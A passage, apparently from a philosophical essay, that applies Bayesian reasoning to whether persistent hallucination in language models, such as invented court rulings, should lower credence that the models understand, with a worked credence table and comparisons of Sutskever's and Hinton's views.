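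Invented court rulings are not independent pieces of evidence. Once someone knows that models invent rulings when lawyers ask for precedents, she should expect more of them on either hypothesis, and the next one should hardly change her credence in $U$. If she applied the ratio of 0.95/0.99 separately to a hundred invented rulings, her credence would wrongly drop from 50% to below 2%.

Accounting for the failed forecasts requires a finer division of the views. Suppose someone gives 50% to deflationism, 40% to inflationism with no forecast that fabrication will end, and 10% to inflationism with a forecast that it will have ended by now. She thinks fabrication was 99% likely to persist under each of the first two views and 2% likely under the third, allowing for a dispute over what counts as ending.

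| View | Before | Chance of persistence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationism | 50% | 99% | 55% |
| Inflationism without the forecast | 40% | 99% | 44% |
| Inflationism with the forecast | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

The forecast is nearly refuted, but inflationism as a whole falls only from 50% to about 45%. If she had put 40% on the version with the forecast and 10% on the version without it, inflationism would have fallen to about 18%. The failure should therefore trouble an inflationist more if she tied her view closely to the forecast. Sutskever, who expected understanding and human feedback together to remove hallucination, has more to revise than Hinton, who thinks people confabulate all the time.

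A different pattern of errors could lower credence in $U$ much more than persistent hallucination does. Suppose models often gave the wrong kind of answer to ordinary questions, such as naming a galaxy when asked for the capital of Missouri. If this had a 2% chance of happening if $U$ is true and a 30% chance if $D$ is true, a credence of 50% in $U$ would fall to about 6%, and a credence of 80% would fall to about 21%. The contradictions in the Varghese ruling and the models' answers to the altered riddle about the surgeon are weaker evidence of this kind. How much they count depends on how often current models still make such mistakes and whether they correct them when asked to reread the text.
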